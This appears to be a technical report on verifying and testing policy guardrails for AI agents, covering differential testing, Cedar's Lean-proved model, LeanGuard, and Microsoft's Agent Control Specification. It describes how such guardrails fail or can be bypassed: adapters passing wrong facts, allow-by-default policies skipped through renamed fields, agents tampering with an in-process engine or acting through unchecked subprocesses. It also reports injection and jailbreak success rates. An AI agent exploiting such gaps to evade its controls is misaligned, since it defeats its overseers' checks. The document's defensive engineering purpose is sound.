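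People easily forget to vary settings because they don't always think of them as inputs. When McKeeman's team first generated random compiler options along with the programs, a compiler could not process its own standard files in the first test. A guardrail's decisions may depend on its configuration, the working folder or earlier actions in the session, and a generator that varies only the tool call will not test their effects.

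Some differences are deliberate. Brave, a browser built on Chromium, rejects certain settings that would reveal more about a user's browsing to other sites. These rejections explained all 88 differences between Brave and the matching version of Chrome in the first round. A company may also want a stricter guardrail on its production servers than on its developers' laptops. The team then needs a list of accepted differences, or every run will report them again.

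Such a list should be public. Firefox and Safari also restrict these privacy settings, but Rautenstrauch and colleagues found exceptions that neither developer had documented, so some users had less privacy than they had reason to expect. Mozilla replied that Firefox's exceptions were intentional but agreed that the documentation should explain one of them.

### Errors that implementations share

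Differential testing misses the mistakes that implementations share, so its value depends on how often they make the same ones. For two guardrails, f and g, that can only allow or deny, the share of f's mistakes that the comparison misses is

P(g is wrong | f is wrong).

If g's mistakes are independent of f's and affect one request in 1,000, the comparison misses only 0.1 percent of f's mistakes, but it may miss nearly all of them if developers translated g from f line by line. Comparison works better for compilers, because a program's output can be wrong in many ways and two faulty compilers will often produce different wrong outputs. Two guardrails that are both wrong about whether to allow a request always agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

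Writing the programs separately has limited benefit, because people working separately can still make mistakes in the same difficult part of a problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program then ran on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than independent mistakes would explain.

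A second implementation is still useful because it reveals mistakes that the two don't share, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests. A team can reduce this problem by comparing its guardrail with a different kind of reference, such as the formal model that Cedar's developers use in random testing.

The question is more pressing now that one language model can write all the implementations. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, Di Santi (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna write ten authorization engines from one fixed specification, which has nine rules about who may read, write or approve three resources. The model wrote each engine in a separate run, without seeing the earlier ones. All ten engines passed all 1,020 tests: 12 chosen cases, eight invalid requests and 1,000 random requests, for which a separately written reference program supplied the expected answers.

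This result is encouraging, and the specification probably accounts for much of it. It defines several behaviors that differ between other policy engines: a request that matches no rule is denied, a prohibition overrides any permit, and a missing field produces an error. Two of its rules deliberately conflict, with the permit listed first, so an engine that stopped at the first match would have failed.

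Ten successes are a small sample. Even if the model wrote a faulty engine 25 percent of the time, about 6 percent of such experiments would produce ten good ones in a row. The engines all came from the same model and prompt, so all ten could share a misreading of the specification. It was therefore important that Di Santi tested them against the reference program and not just against each other.

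The problem was also small enough for a much stronger test. With four users, three resources, three actions, three networks and 24 hours, there are only

4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 24 = 2,592

valid requests. Running all of them would have settled whether the engines agree with the reference program on valid input. Invalid input is harder because there is no limit to the ways a request can be malformed, and each engine contains its own code for reading JSON. The specification's list of invalid requests to test includes missing, extra and unknown values but not a repeated field, the ambiguity on which CouchDB's two parsers disagreed.

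## Checking implementations against a formal model: the Cedar policy language

Two guardrails that share a mistake can agree on millions of test requests. Cedar's developers reduce this risk by comparing their production engine with a *formal model*, a short program that defines the correct behavior, written in a language that can also check proofs about the program. This is ordinary differential testing, except that they have proved security properties of the model.

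Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, call the process *verification-guided development*. Most of them worked at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which developed Cedar. The process has four steps:

1. The developers write a model of each core component in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The model is executable, so it can decide requests itself.
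2. They prove properties of the model, and Lean checks every step of each proof.
3. They write the production engine separately in Rust, with the optimizations and error messages that users need.
4. They generate random inputs, run both programs on each one and investigate any difference.

According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, no new version of Cedar comes out until its model, proofs and tests are up to date.

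The table gives sizes in lines of code as of early 2024. The evaluator checks whether a request satisfies a policy statement, and the authorizer combines the results into a decision.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | Not needed |
| Parser | None | None | 4,114 |
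| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

AWS counts 24,915 lines of Rust code, more than the table does, at least partly because its total includes many test cases. The model is about a tenth the size of the Rust code by the table's count and a fifteenth by AWS's, so a developer can read it to find out exactly how Cedar treats an odd case. The parser has no model, partly because the developers weren't sure what they could usefully prove about a parser.

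### What the developers proved

Cedar allows a request exactly when P ≠ ∅ and F = ∅, where P and F are again the sets of matching permit and forbid statements. The Lean code for this step is almost a transcription of the formula. The main proved properties are:

- Cedar allows a request only if it satisfies at least one permit statement.
- If a request satisfies any forbid statement, Cedar denies it.
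- The order of the statements makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as an attempt to read a field that the resource doesn't have.

The first three follow almost directly from the formula, and the proof that forbid overrides permit takes only a few lines. The proofs are still useful because they will fail if a developer accidentally breaks one of these properties while reorganizing the model.

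The fourth property, *validator soundness*, was much harder to prove, taking 18 person-days. According to *Cedar* (2024), the paper that defines the language, the guarantee requires that the request and data fit the schema and that every user or resource named in the policy or request exist in the data. The theorem covers only type errors. Arithmetic can still overflow (produce a number too large to store), and Cedar skips a statement that fails this way too.

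The developers also proved that the model's functions always finish. For large policies, they proved that considering only the statements that could apply to a request never changes the decision.

### Generating tests that reach the evaluator

If a program generated a policy, some data and a request independently, the policy would usually refer to users or fields that don't exist. Both engines would report an error and agree, which would reveal little about ordinary decisions. Cedar's main generator therefore works in order:

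1. It generates a schema, which might say that rooms have a numeric capacity.
2. It generates data that fits the schema, such as three rooms with capacities.
3. It generates policies and requests that use those rooms and compare their capacities with numbers.

Well-formed policies rarely test the error handling, so a second generator also produces conditions with type errors. The developers had hoped to use only this one, because their fuzzer prioritizes inputs that reach code it hasn't yet run, and they expected this to lead to well-formed conditions. It didn't work well enough, so they kept both generators. A third generator combines several statements that have no conditions, to test how the authorizer resolves conflicts.

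A test generator can reach every line of code and still produce weak tests. In a typical run, 35.5 percent of the conditions from the main generator were simply "true" or "false". The developers added a generator that builds expressions of every type, including text and numbers, and 9.7 percent of its Boolean expressions were simply "true" or "false".

Each kind of test runs for six hours a day on four virtual processors, and most get through millions of inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues report a median decision time of 6 microseconds in Lean and 10 in Rust, while AWS reports averages of 5 and 7. At 16 microseconds for one decision in each language, a million comparisons take 16 seconds of evaluation, so the Lean model's speed does not limit the number of tests.

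### Bugs found and missed

Sources differ on how many bugs the process has found. The 2023 talk *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* mentions dozens in the model and the implementation together. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports 25 from differential testing and 4 from failed proofs, when the model was still in Dafny, an earlier choice of proof language. *Cedar* gives "nearly two dozen" from testing as of March 2024. The most detailed count is from Disselkoen and colleagues, whose paper was accepted in April 2024: 21 from testing and 4 from proofs. (Shah's 25 happens to equal 21 + 4, so the two may be counting the same bugs differently.)

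Comparing the Rust code with the model found only 10 of the 21 bugs. The other 11 came from *property-based tests*, which run the Rust code alone and check a general rule. For example, the developers test the parser without a model by checking that Cedar can write a policy out as text and read back the same policy.

In one of the 10 disagreements, the model and the engine computed the length of a piece of text differently, using a function from an early, unreleased version of Cedar. Text length can reasonably be measured in at least three ways: in bytes, in *code points* (the numbered units of the Unicode standard) or in characters that a reader sees. An accented letter can be one visible character, two code points and three bytes. Neither program had an obvious bug, and the developers removed the function because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them. Without the comparison,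 a rule limiting the length of a file name might have meant different things in later implementations.

Four more of the disagreements concerned IP addresses. In one, the Rust engine accepted octal (base-eight) numbers in an address and the model did not. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. A disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the code or the model needs fixing. The developers sometimes used the Rust code as the reference and tested a new model against it before trying to prove anything.

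All four bugs found through proofs were in the validator. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it always finishes. While writing this proof, the developers found that their definition of the validator could run forever on some inputs. Random testing had missed this because the generators were extremely unlikely to produce such an input.

The paper lists nine bugs that testing missed, including that one. The most serious for a guardrail was probably an error in the Rust evaluator's `in` operator, which decides whether a user belongs to a group or a file to a folder. The generators had not produced an input that triggered it. Several other bugs involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically create.

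### Why the Rust engine has tests instead of a proof

The developers considered two ways to prove the production code itself correct. One was to write all of Cedar in Lean and compile it to C. They rejected this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and debugging could mean tracing generated C code back to its Lean source. The other was to verify the Rust code directly, but in 2024 they judged the tools too limited, since these supported only some styles of Rust and little of its standard library.

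Another AWS team chose something close to the first option. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes an engine that its developers wrote and verified in Dafny, then compiled to readable Java. They also compared it with production behavior on 10¹⁵ samples, far more than Cedar's daily tests use, though production samples are mostly ordinary requests.

The second option has become more practical since 2024. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about Rust code as programmers wrote it, using Aeneas, one of the tools Cedar's developers had considered. AI agents write most of the proofs, and Lean checks them, so a mistake by an agent can't make a false theorem pass. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes a similar approach. People still have to check that each theorem states the intended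 property, and cryptographic code differs from a policy engine. If the method carries over, Cedar could eventually replace some of its random tests with proofs.

### Which copies of Cedar the assurance covers

The proofs apply to the Lean model, and the daily tests give weaker assurance that the same properties hold for the Rust engine. Other programming languages get Cedar in one of two ways. Cedar's list of repositories describes the Java version as "bindings" and the Go version as an "implementation". The bindings are a thin layer that lets a Java program call the Rust engine, so they reuse its decision logic. They also contain some code that the proofs don't cover, such as Cedar's Java class for dates.

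The Go version, cedar-go, is a separate engine written by the security company StrongDM. StrongDM runs Cedar's shared test collection on every proposed change and reports that its own tests execute every line of the library. With each release, Cedar's developers save a small set of their fuzzer's inputs as the shared collection, which makes it a conformance suite with unusually varied cases. But the Go engine is tested on the same saved inputs until somebody updates them, while the Rust engine is tested on new random inputs every day.

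There are several documented differences between the two engines:

- As of April 2026, Cedar listed policy templates, partial evaluation, the formatter and command-line tools as missing from Go. The schema validator was only experimental.
- The change log in Cedar (2025) records that version 0.3.1 resolved an ambiguity in how cedar-go parsed policies and began rejecting reserved words wherever it should. Earlier versions could therefore accept policy text that the language forbids.
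- Version 0.3.2 added dates and durations before anyone had formally analyzed them in the Lean specification. For a time, the Go engine had a feature with no proved model behind it.

The experimental validator also differed from the Rust one. *Add corpus coverage cases and validation updates* (Hassey, 2026) proposed changes in March to bring the two closer on "or" conditions, if-then-else expressions and empty lists of actions, among other things. A reviewer said they did not fully understand many of the changes but wrote, "I have faith in the test methodology." Hassey closed the proposal the same day without merging it. These differences affect which policies the validator accepts, not how the authorizer decides a request. A team that uses cedar-go can avoid them by validating its policies with the Rust tool before deployment.

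Other people can also write Cedar engines. iann0036 (2023) published *polai*, an experimental engine in Go, and warned that it lacked the official engine's guarantees. A product that advertises "Cedar policies" might use any of these engines, so a buyer should ask which one and which version.

### Comparing two policies on every possible request

A model also makes it possible to compare policies without running them on samples. Suppose a developer tidies ten Cedar statements into six and wants to know whether any decision has changed. An *SMT solver* can answer this. It is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. The analysis has four steps:

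1. Translate both policies into formulas in which the request and the stored data are unknowns.
2. Ask the solver for values on which one policy allows the request and the other denies it.
3. If the solver finds some, convert them into a concrete request and data that the developer can inspect.
4. If there are none, report that the policies are equivalent for all requests and data that fit the schema.

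A mistake in the translation could make the tool report that two different policies are equivalent. To prevent this, Torlak (2026) built the translation and the conversion back in Lean and proved both correct in *SymCert*. If the solver works correctly, an "equivalent" result is always right and every counterexample is real. Torlak used this framework to verify five analyses for an AWS service, including checks for whether a policy allows everything, denies everything or allows everything another policy allows.

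A demonstration tool found overlooked interactions in three of eight example applications, such as one statement making another redundant. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Developers later translated the analyses into Rust for production, where daily random tests compare them with the Lean originals. As with the Cedar engine, the proofs apply to the Lean code rather than the deployed Rust code.

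Two Cedar policies are equivalent here if they give the same decisions under Cedar's rules. The analysis can't compare a Cedar policy with a Rego one or find differences between the Rust and Go engines.

### A guardrail that runs in Lean

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) run the policy check for each tool call in Lean, so the proved program is also the deployed one. They accept the drawbacks of using Lean in production, which Cedar's developers wanted to avoid.

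A LeanGuard policy has permits, which make an action eligible, forbids, which block it, and requirements, which must also hold. If pᵢ, rᵢ and fᵢ are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to a call, then

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no rule fails with an error.

The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. If a prohibition depends on a label that is missing, LeanGuard denies the call, whereas Cedar would skip the prohibition. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example to let an agent cancel a flight only after looking up its details. The researchers proved that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate logical definition of the policy. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so checking them doesn't delay individual calls.

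The researchers tested five Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecommunications. Without the guardrail, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. The zero mostly confirms that the blocking mechanism worked, because the same policy defined violations and decided which calls to block. Task completion is a better measure of whether the guardrail is usable. Agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the guardrail and 68.9 percent when it only refused calls. When it also gave the agent the rule that the call had broken, they completed 70.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the unguarded rate.

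In a second test, which included attacks, the guardrail reduced the success rate of direct attempts to make the agent misbehave from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and that of instructions hidden in material the agent read from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the policy allowed almost no changes to data, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Telecommunications was a fairer case because its legitimate tasks rarely required changes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75 percent.

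Some attacks need no tool call. In customer service and travel, attacks where the harm was in the text of the agent's reply succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with the guardrail and 41.0 percent without it.

### The adapter, the data and the author's intent

A proof about the decision procedure assumes that the procedure's inputs are right. If an adapter passes on a file edit without the path, as CATP's did for Codex, even an engine with a complete proof will evaluate a wrong description of the edit. LeanGuard also has an adapter, and faults in it accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped in the customer-service tests. Those faults failed safely, but an adapter that reported a false fact without an error could let a forbidden call through.

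User consent raises a similar problem. A LeanGuard rule can require that the customer has confirmed an exact purchase, and the proof covers whether a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not how a conversation becomes a confirmation. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and the researchers found cases where it produced incorrect evidence.

Two hosts of the same Cedar engine can also supply it with different data. Suppose a schema puts "edit" and "delete" in a group called "changes", and a policy forbids interns from performing any action in that group. AWS explains that Cedar doesn't use the schema when it evaluates a request, so the calling program has to supply the group memberships each time. AWS's hosted service, Verified Permissions, adds them automatically. If a team moves from that service to the open-source engine and forgets to supply them,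 Cedar no longer treats "delete" as part of "changes", and the prohibition doesn't apply. A broad permit would then let an intern delete files without any error, even though both systems implement Cedar correctly.

Finally, the policy may not express what its author wanted. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets her band download an unreleased album. One natural design gives each user a role such as "band member" and lets anyone with that role download the album. The policy is valid, but it also lets in the members of every other band. No later check can detect this, because the schema records only that someone is in a band, not which one.

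AutoCedar has a person or a model approve small statements of each requirement before a language model writes the policy. From these statements, it calculates a lower limit (requests the policy must allow) and an upper limit (requests it may allow), and Cedar's analysis tools check the finished policy against both. In 200 cases with a reference policy, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 22 cases show that formal checks against an approved target don't guarantee the intended policy.

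*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) generates Cedar policies from an agent's instructions and builds the schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. Checking the policies against this schema can expose a rule about a field that no tool has, but it can't show that a refund limit of $500 should have been $50.

LeanGuard's policies had a mild form of this problem. The researchers drafted the 45 rules for the customer-service tests with an AI tool and corrected them by hand, but two ended up stricter than the written policy and stopped 164 calls. The proofs still held because they cover only the rules themselves, not whether the rules match the written policy.

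### The cost of keeping a model

Cedar's developers have rebuilt their model once, moving it from Dafny to Lean. Cedar's (2023) proposal for the move said the Dafny model was about 6,000 lines long. Dafny tries to find proofs automatically, which worked well for simple properties of the authorizer but less well for validator soundness. The developers wanted to switch while the model was still fairly small, even though they had to maintain both versions during the move. They retired the Dafny version in March 2024.

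Every new language feature also needs a model and proofs. Torlak recorded the effort for three of them, in lines added and person-days:

| Feature | Cedar's model and proofs | SymCert's model and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists of permitted entities | 107 lines, 3 days | 22 lines, a few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 950 lines, 26 days | 2,537 lines, 8 days |
| Tags on users and resources | 367 lines, 1 day | 1,261 lines, 4 days |

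The first version of SymCert took 158 hours of modeling and 505 hours of proof work. With that in place, Torlak modeled and proved all five analyses in one working day. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced about 8,000 lines of fragile proof for only part of the language, so the way the proofs are organized greatly affects the effort required.

The method also limits which features Cedar can include. Users had often asked for dates and times, but Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024) explains that time zones and leap years had delayed them. The developers add only features they can model in Lean and analyze with a solver, so they looked for a smaller set of date features that would still be useful. Some of the 26 days in the table went into resolving ambiguities in that proposal. Otherwise, other implementers would have had to resolve them and might have done so differently.

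Disselkoen and colleagues consider the effort worthwhile because an error in the engine could affect every application that relies on it. The method let them write fast, conventional Rust that ordinary Rust programmers can maintain, and they used it to find bugs that code review and ordinary tests had missed. Checking all the proofs and compiling the model takes about three minutes. A company with one small guardrail has less to gain from proofs, but it could still write a short, readable reference version of its rules and compare the guardrail's results with it on random inputs.

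## One decision engine shared by every language

A company can write one policy engine and have every language call it, instead of keeping several engines consistent. Cedar's Java bindings, for example, call its Rust engine. Guardrails that call the same engine can't evaluate a rule differently, so any remaining disagreement comes from what they send to the engine or what they do with its decision.

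### Three ways to share it

With *bindings*, the engine is a library that runs inside the agent's process. A *compiled module*, such as the WebAssembly that OPA produces, also runs there, but a host program has to load it and supply some of its functions. A *decision service* is a separate program that receives requests and returns decisions. It can run on a remote server or in a container beside the agent (a sidecar).

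| | Bindings | Compiled module | Decision service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A function call | A function call and some data conversion | A message to another program and back |
| Updating the engine | Rebuild or update every application | Send every host the new module | Update the service once |
| If the engine fails | The host handles the error, or the whole process crashes | The host handles errors and empty results | The host decides what a timeout means |
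| Who can tamper with it | Any code in the agent's process | Any code in the agent's process | Whoever controls the service |

Delay is rarely a good reason to choose one way of sharing the engine over another. The introduction to Microsoft's open-source *agent governance toolkit* gives median times of 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate one rule inside the process, 0.029 for 100 rules and 0.091 for a complete enforcement step. It calls this roughly 10,000 times faster than a call to a language model, which implies that the model takes about a second. A service that took 10 milliseconds would be about 100 times slower than the library but would add only about 1 percent to a step with one model call. The delay would matter more for a check that runs on every fragment of a streamed reply.

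Running the decision engine as a service makes policy changes much simpler. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a design in which an administrator adds a rule to a central store in the control plane, and the existing enforcement points apply it without changes to any agent's code, model or prompt. An engine built into each application as a library can also fetch rules centrally, but each application keeps the engine version it shipped with. Three applications may then run three versions of the engine, and those versions can drift apart like any other implementations.

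If the engine runs as a service, an outage affects every agent at once. The agents all stop working if they fail closed, and all lose their guardrail if they fail open. Each language also needs its own client, and one client may deny a call after a two-second timeout while another lets it proceed.

### Five packages in spring 2026

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit shows both approaches, because it began with a separate engine for each language and then adopted a shared one. At its launch on 2 April 2026, Microsoft listed three ways to write policies: YAML rules, Rego and Cedar. It said the TypeScript and .NET packages brought "the same governance capabilities" to developers on those platforms. (.NET is Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages.) But a feature matrix that Microsoft (2026) published the same month, for version 3.1.0, shows large differences:

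| Feature | Python | TypeScript | .NET | Rust | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules written in program code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rego | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cedar | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ready-made connections to agent frameworks | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

A team with a Rego policy in Python would have had to rewrite it for a Go service. Even the YAML rules ran on a different engine in each language, and Microsoft told contributors to match the Python version's behavior. Contributors sometimes did this by porting code. For example, *feat(rust): add execution rings and lifecycle management to Rust SDK* (imran-siddique, 2026) ported "execution rings", four privilege levels for agents, from Python to Rust.

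Those rings also show that a check mark in a feature matrix can mean little. The April matrix marks them as implemented in every language but TypeScript, while the text below it lists them among the features available only in Python. When version 3.6.0 began enforcing the rings in May, Microsoft's release notes, *Releases*, described them as "previously stubs", or placeholders.

The gap in policy languages narrowed quickly. The notes for 3.6.0 mention an OPA backend for .NET and Cedar support for TypeScript. By 29 May, Microsoft's .NET package, version 4.0.0, could load both Rego and Cedar and offered four ways to resolve conflicts between YAML rules. If one rule allows the email tool and another blocks it, "deny overrides" blocks the call and "allow overrides" lets it through. In Microsoft's sample, the developer sets the method in the program, not in the policy file, so two teams can share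 the file and get opposite decisions.

The packages' contents and version numbers also drifted. The TypeScript package for 3.2.0 lacked its encryption module because it was built before a needed fix was in place. In May, Microsoft corrected a .NET package that was still numbered 3.3.0 when the toolkit had reached 3.5.0, then introduced a single version file for Python, TypeScript, .NET and Rust. Neither mistake involved policy decisions, but a shared engine can have the same problems because it also reaches users through separate packages.

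Microsoft reported more than 9,500 tests and continuous fuzzing at launch. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, counts 992 conformance tests based on ten specifications, including 68 for the policy engine. Neither total shows how many tests run in all five languages, and only those tests can reveal that one language's engine has drifted from the rest.

### The Agent Control Specification

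On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which combines a shared engine with rules for how programs call it. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* warns against confusing it with the Agent Control Standard, a separate project with the same initials that the security company Zenity launched six days earlier.

A file called the *manifest* names the policies, the tools and the points at which each policy applies. There are eight possible points, which come in pairs: the start and end of a session, the user's input and the final answer, before and after a model call, and before and after a tool call. At each point where a policy applies, the check proceeds as follows:

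1. The host, meaning the program that runs the agent, assembles a *snapshot* of everything the policy may need. This can include the proposed call, the user's role, earlier calls and the sensitivity of data the agent has read.
2. ACS arranges this into a standard form, the *canonical input*. It has fields for the point in the agent's work, the item under review, the full snapshot, any added evidence and facts about the tool.
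3. If the manifest asks for evidence from a classifier, a language model or an outside service, ACS calls the host's code for it and adds the result.
4. The policy, usually in Rego or Cedar, returns a decision.
5. ACS puts the decision into a standard form, the *verdict*, and the host carries it out.

The shared decision engine is written in Rust, with bindings for Python, Node (which runs JavaScript outside the browser) and .NET. It keeps no state between calls. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the project's documentation page, the possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. A transform verdict replaces part of the content, for example to remove a secret. If the verdict is escalate and no approval system is available, the host must block the action.

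Failures inside ACS also result in denial. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the README for the Rust core, reserves reasons that begin with `runtime_error:` for these cases and forbids policies from using them. An auditor or a test driver can therefore tell a broken guardrail from one that correctly refused a request.

Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same manifest, snapshot and mode, provided the "dispatcher outputs" also match. A *dispatcher* is the component that runs a policy or collects evidence. In Microsoft's Rego tutorial, the Rust core relies on OPA's separate command-line program, which each machine must have installed. Two servers with identical ACS packages but different versions of OPA would therefore have different Rego engines, so a team needs to pin the versions of both OPA and ACS. Support for the policy languages is also optional when compiling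 the core, although Microsoft's *agent_control_specification_core 0.3.1-beta.0* lists both OPA and Cedar as on by default.

### One email in two languages

Microsoft illustrated ACS with an agent that must not send email outside the company. The manifest applies one Rego policy before each tool call and specifies where ACS can find the tool's name and arguments. A Python host and a Node host load the same manifest and submit the same snapshot, which describes a message to an outside address.

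| Step | Python | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Load the manifest | `AgentControl.from_path` | `AgentControl.fromPath` |
| Ask for a verdict | `evaluate_intervention_point` | `evaluateInterventionPoint` |
| Read the decision | `result.verdict.decision.value` | `result.verdict.decision` |
| Result | `deny` | `deny` |

The two programs differ only in naming and in how they read the result. Neither contains the rule about outside addresses, so neither can implement it incorrectly.

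This example does not test equivalence. Microsoft also has *parity fixtures*, saved snapshots that it runs through more than one language package to check that the verdicts match. Its announcement says these compare .NET with Rust, and does not mention Python or Node. The README describes a basic installation check for Python, Node and .NET, with one request to allow and one to deny. Bindings are thin, but they still convert text, numbers and missing values between languages, so the fixtures should cover every binding.

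Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* builds a fuller version in Python. Its policy allows an ordinary message, removes a tracking code from another, and blocks any message to an address at `example.net`, which represents the outside world. A helper function requests a verdict, sends the email only if the verdict permits it, and then submits the result for a second check. In the last step, the reader changes the manifest so that the tool's name is read from a field that doesn't exist, and ACS denies the call.

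The tutorial's policy has a weakness that a shared core does not remove. If a message has both an outside address and a tracking code, one rule returns "deny" and another returns "transform". Rego reports this conflict as an error, so ACS should deny the message as a runtime failure. Denying the message is correct, but the log would list a malfunction as the reason instead of the outside address.

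The other, more serious weakness is that the policy allows by default and reads the recipient from a field called `to`. If another host's email tool names that field `recipient`, Rego treats `to` as undefined and the rule against outside addresses doesn't apply. ACS reports no error because the manifest's paths are all valid, so the default takes effect and the message goes out. A policy that denied by default and allowed only recognized internal addresses would block it.

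### What each host still has to do

ACS standardizes the outer form of the request, but the host fills it in. CATP had the same division of work, and its shared engine allowed a file edit because the path was buried in a patch. In ACS, the developer of each host still has to:

- call ACS at every point where the policy should apply
- put the right facts in the snapshot
- supply the code that collects evidence
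- carry out the verdict.

Because the core has no memory, the host also has to track the session. Suppose a policy stops an agent from posting to a shared chat after it has read a confidential document. The Python host adds the label "confidential" to every later snapshot, but the developer of the Node host forgets to. The core correctly denies the post from Python and allows it from Node.

A correct verdict can also have no effect if the calling program doesn't act on it. The short programs in Microsoft's announcement only check that the answer is "deny" and contain no code that sends or stops an email. The tutorial's helper function is safer because it connects the verdict to the tool. Anyone who calls the engine directly has to write that code themselves. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a wider authorization system, similarly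 treats engines such as OPA as tools that can help make a decision without enforcing it.

### A copy with its own changes

The Agent Governance Toolkit includes its own copy of ACS, which Microsoft plans to use as the policy layer of version 5.0. The copy already differs from the original, or *upstream*, version. The README lists five changes:

- The "transform" verdict replaces *effects*, the original way to modify content.
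- Verdicts and logs can carry evidence.
- Cedar is a built-in policy type.
- The manifest has a section for approval systems.
- The toolkit finds and merges manifests before the engine sees them.

The first change requires hosts to handle a "transform" verdict, and a host written for the original has no code for it. If the host blocks verdicts it doesn't recognize, the user loses a message, but if it blocks only "deny", it sends the text without removing the secret. The last change moves part of the policy's meaning outside the shared core, because the result depends on which files the toolkit finds and how it merges them. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* lists an accepted decision for the toolkit that merging must never weaken a prohibition inherited from a parent policy. Every program that merges manifests has to follow that rule.

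Microsoft documents these differences, but its announcement and the toolkit's README both use the version number 0.3.1-beta, so a developer can't tell from that number alone which contract applies. The announcement says that any package that behaves differently from the specification has a bug, but in the toolkit, its own modified specification is authoritative.

Version 4.1.0 of the toolkit came out on 9 June, a week after the ACS announcement. As of mid-June, its release notes included no case where two language packages returned different verdicts for the same request. This is weak evidence that the packages agree, because the software is a preview and was only two weeks old. Support for Go also seems to be behind. Go had its own package in April, but the ACS documentation lists packages only for Python, Node, .NET and Rust, and the README mentions Go once, in a description of the folders.

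### One bug in every language

If the shared core wrongly allows a request, every language package allows it too, so comparing the packages won't reveal the bug. Such bugs occur in policy engines. In version 4.0.0, released the day before the ACS announcement, Microsoft fixed authorization bypasses in the toolkit's existing "stateless kernel" and in the interface for executing actions.

Separate engines spread this risk but do not reduce it on average. Suppose a company runs five services, and any engine has a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. With one shared engine, there is a 10 percent chance that all five services are exposed. With five independent engines, the chance that at least one is exposed is

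1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

The expected number of exposed services is 0.5 with either a shared engine or separate ones. If a flaw in any service would let an attacker reach the same customer database, the shared engine is better, because the chance that at least one service is exposed is 10 percent rather than 41 percent. Separate engines are better if the worst outcome is losing all five services at once.

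The calculation assumes that the shared engine is no more reliable than the others. In practice, a company can put the effort of testing five engines into testing one, and one fix then reaches every language once it updates the packages. It should still avoid installing a new version everywhere at once, and a team could first try each new core on recorded requests and a single service. Version 4.0.0 includes a tool that replays tests to catch changes in policy behavior.

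### An engine inside the agent's process

The tampering problem affects both bindings and compiled modules. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) objects that Microsoft's toolkit and similar products run in the same process as the agents they govern. The policy engine, the prompts and the tools then share one trust boundary, so a fault or a malicious plug-in on the agent's side may interfere with the guardrail. An agent that can run code in that process might rewrite the engine's memory, which a language model that only produces text can't do. To reduce this risk, Microsoft strengthened the toolkit's in-process sandbox in version 4.0.0 against code that tried to escape through a programming language's standard library.

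Zou and colleagues also object that the checks are optional hooks. A developer can forget one, and a tool can do more than its arguments show. For example, a guardrail might approve a harmless-looking call to a build tool, which then starts another program that the guardrail never checks.

One proposal is to put a mandatory layer between agents and the operating system. The layer would verify each agent's identity, filter what the agent reads, track the origin of what it remembers, and compare approved actions with the requests that the tool and any programs it starts make to the operating system. If the layer worked as designed, it would check actions even when someone forgot to add a hook or a tool started another program.

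Microsoft doesn't claim that the toolkit provides this kind of protection. Zou and colleagues themselves quote its description as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The objection is therefore to relying on such a guardrail alone, and it applies equally to a shared engine and to separate engines in each language.

A company can also run the shared engine outside the agent's process. The toolkit has offered a sidecar container since version 3.6.0, and Microsoft has proposed a decision service behind a gateway for some agents on its Foundry platform. Moving the engine prevents the agent's code from altering it, but the agent can still skip the check if it has another way to act. To prevent that, the company has to give the database password to the gateway instead of the agent, or block the agent's direct network access.

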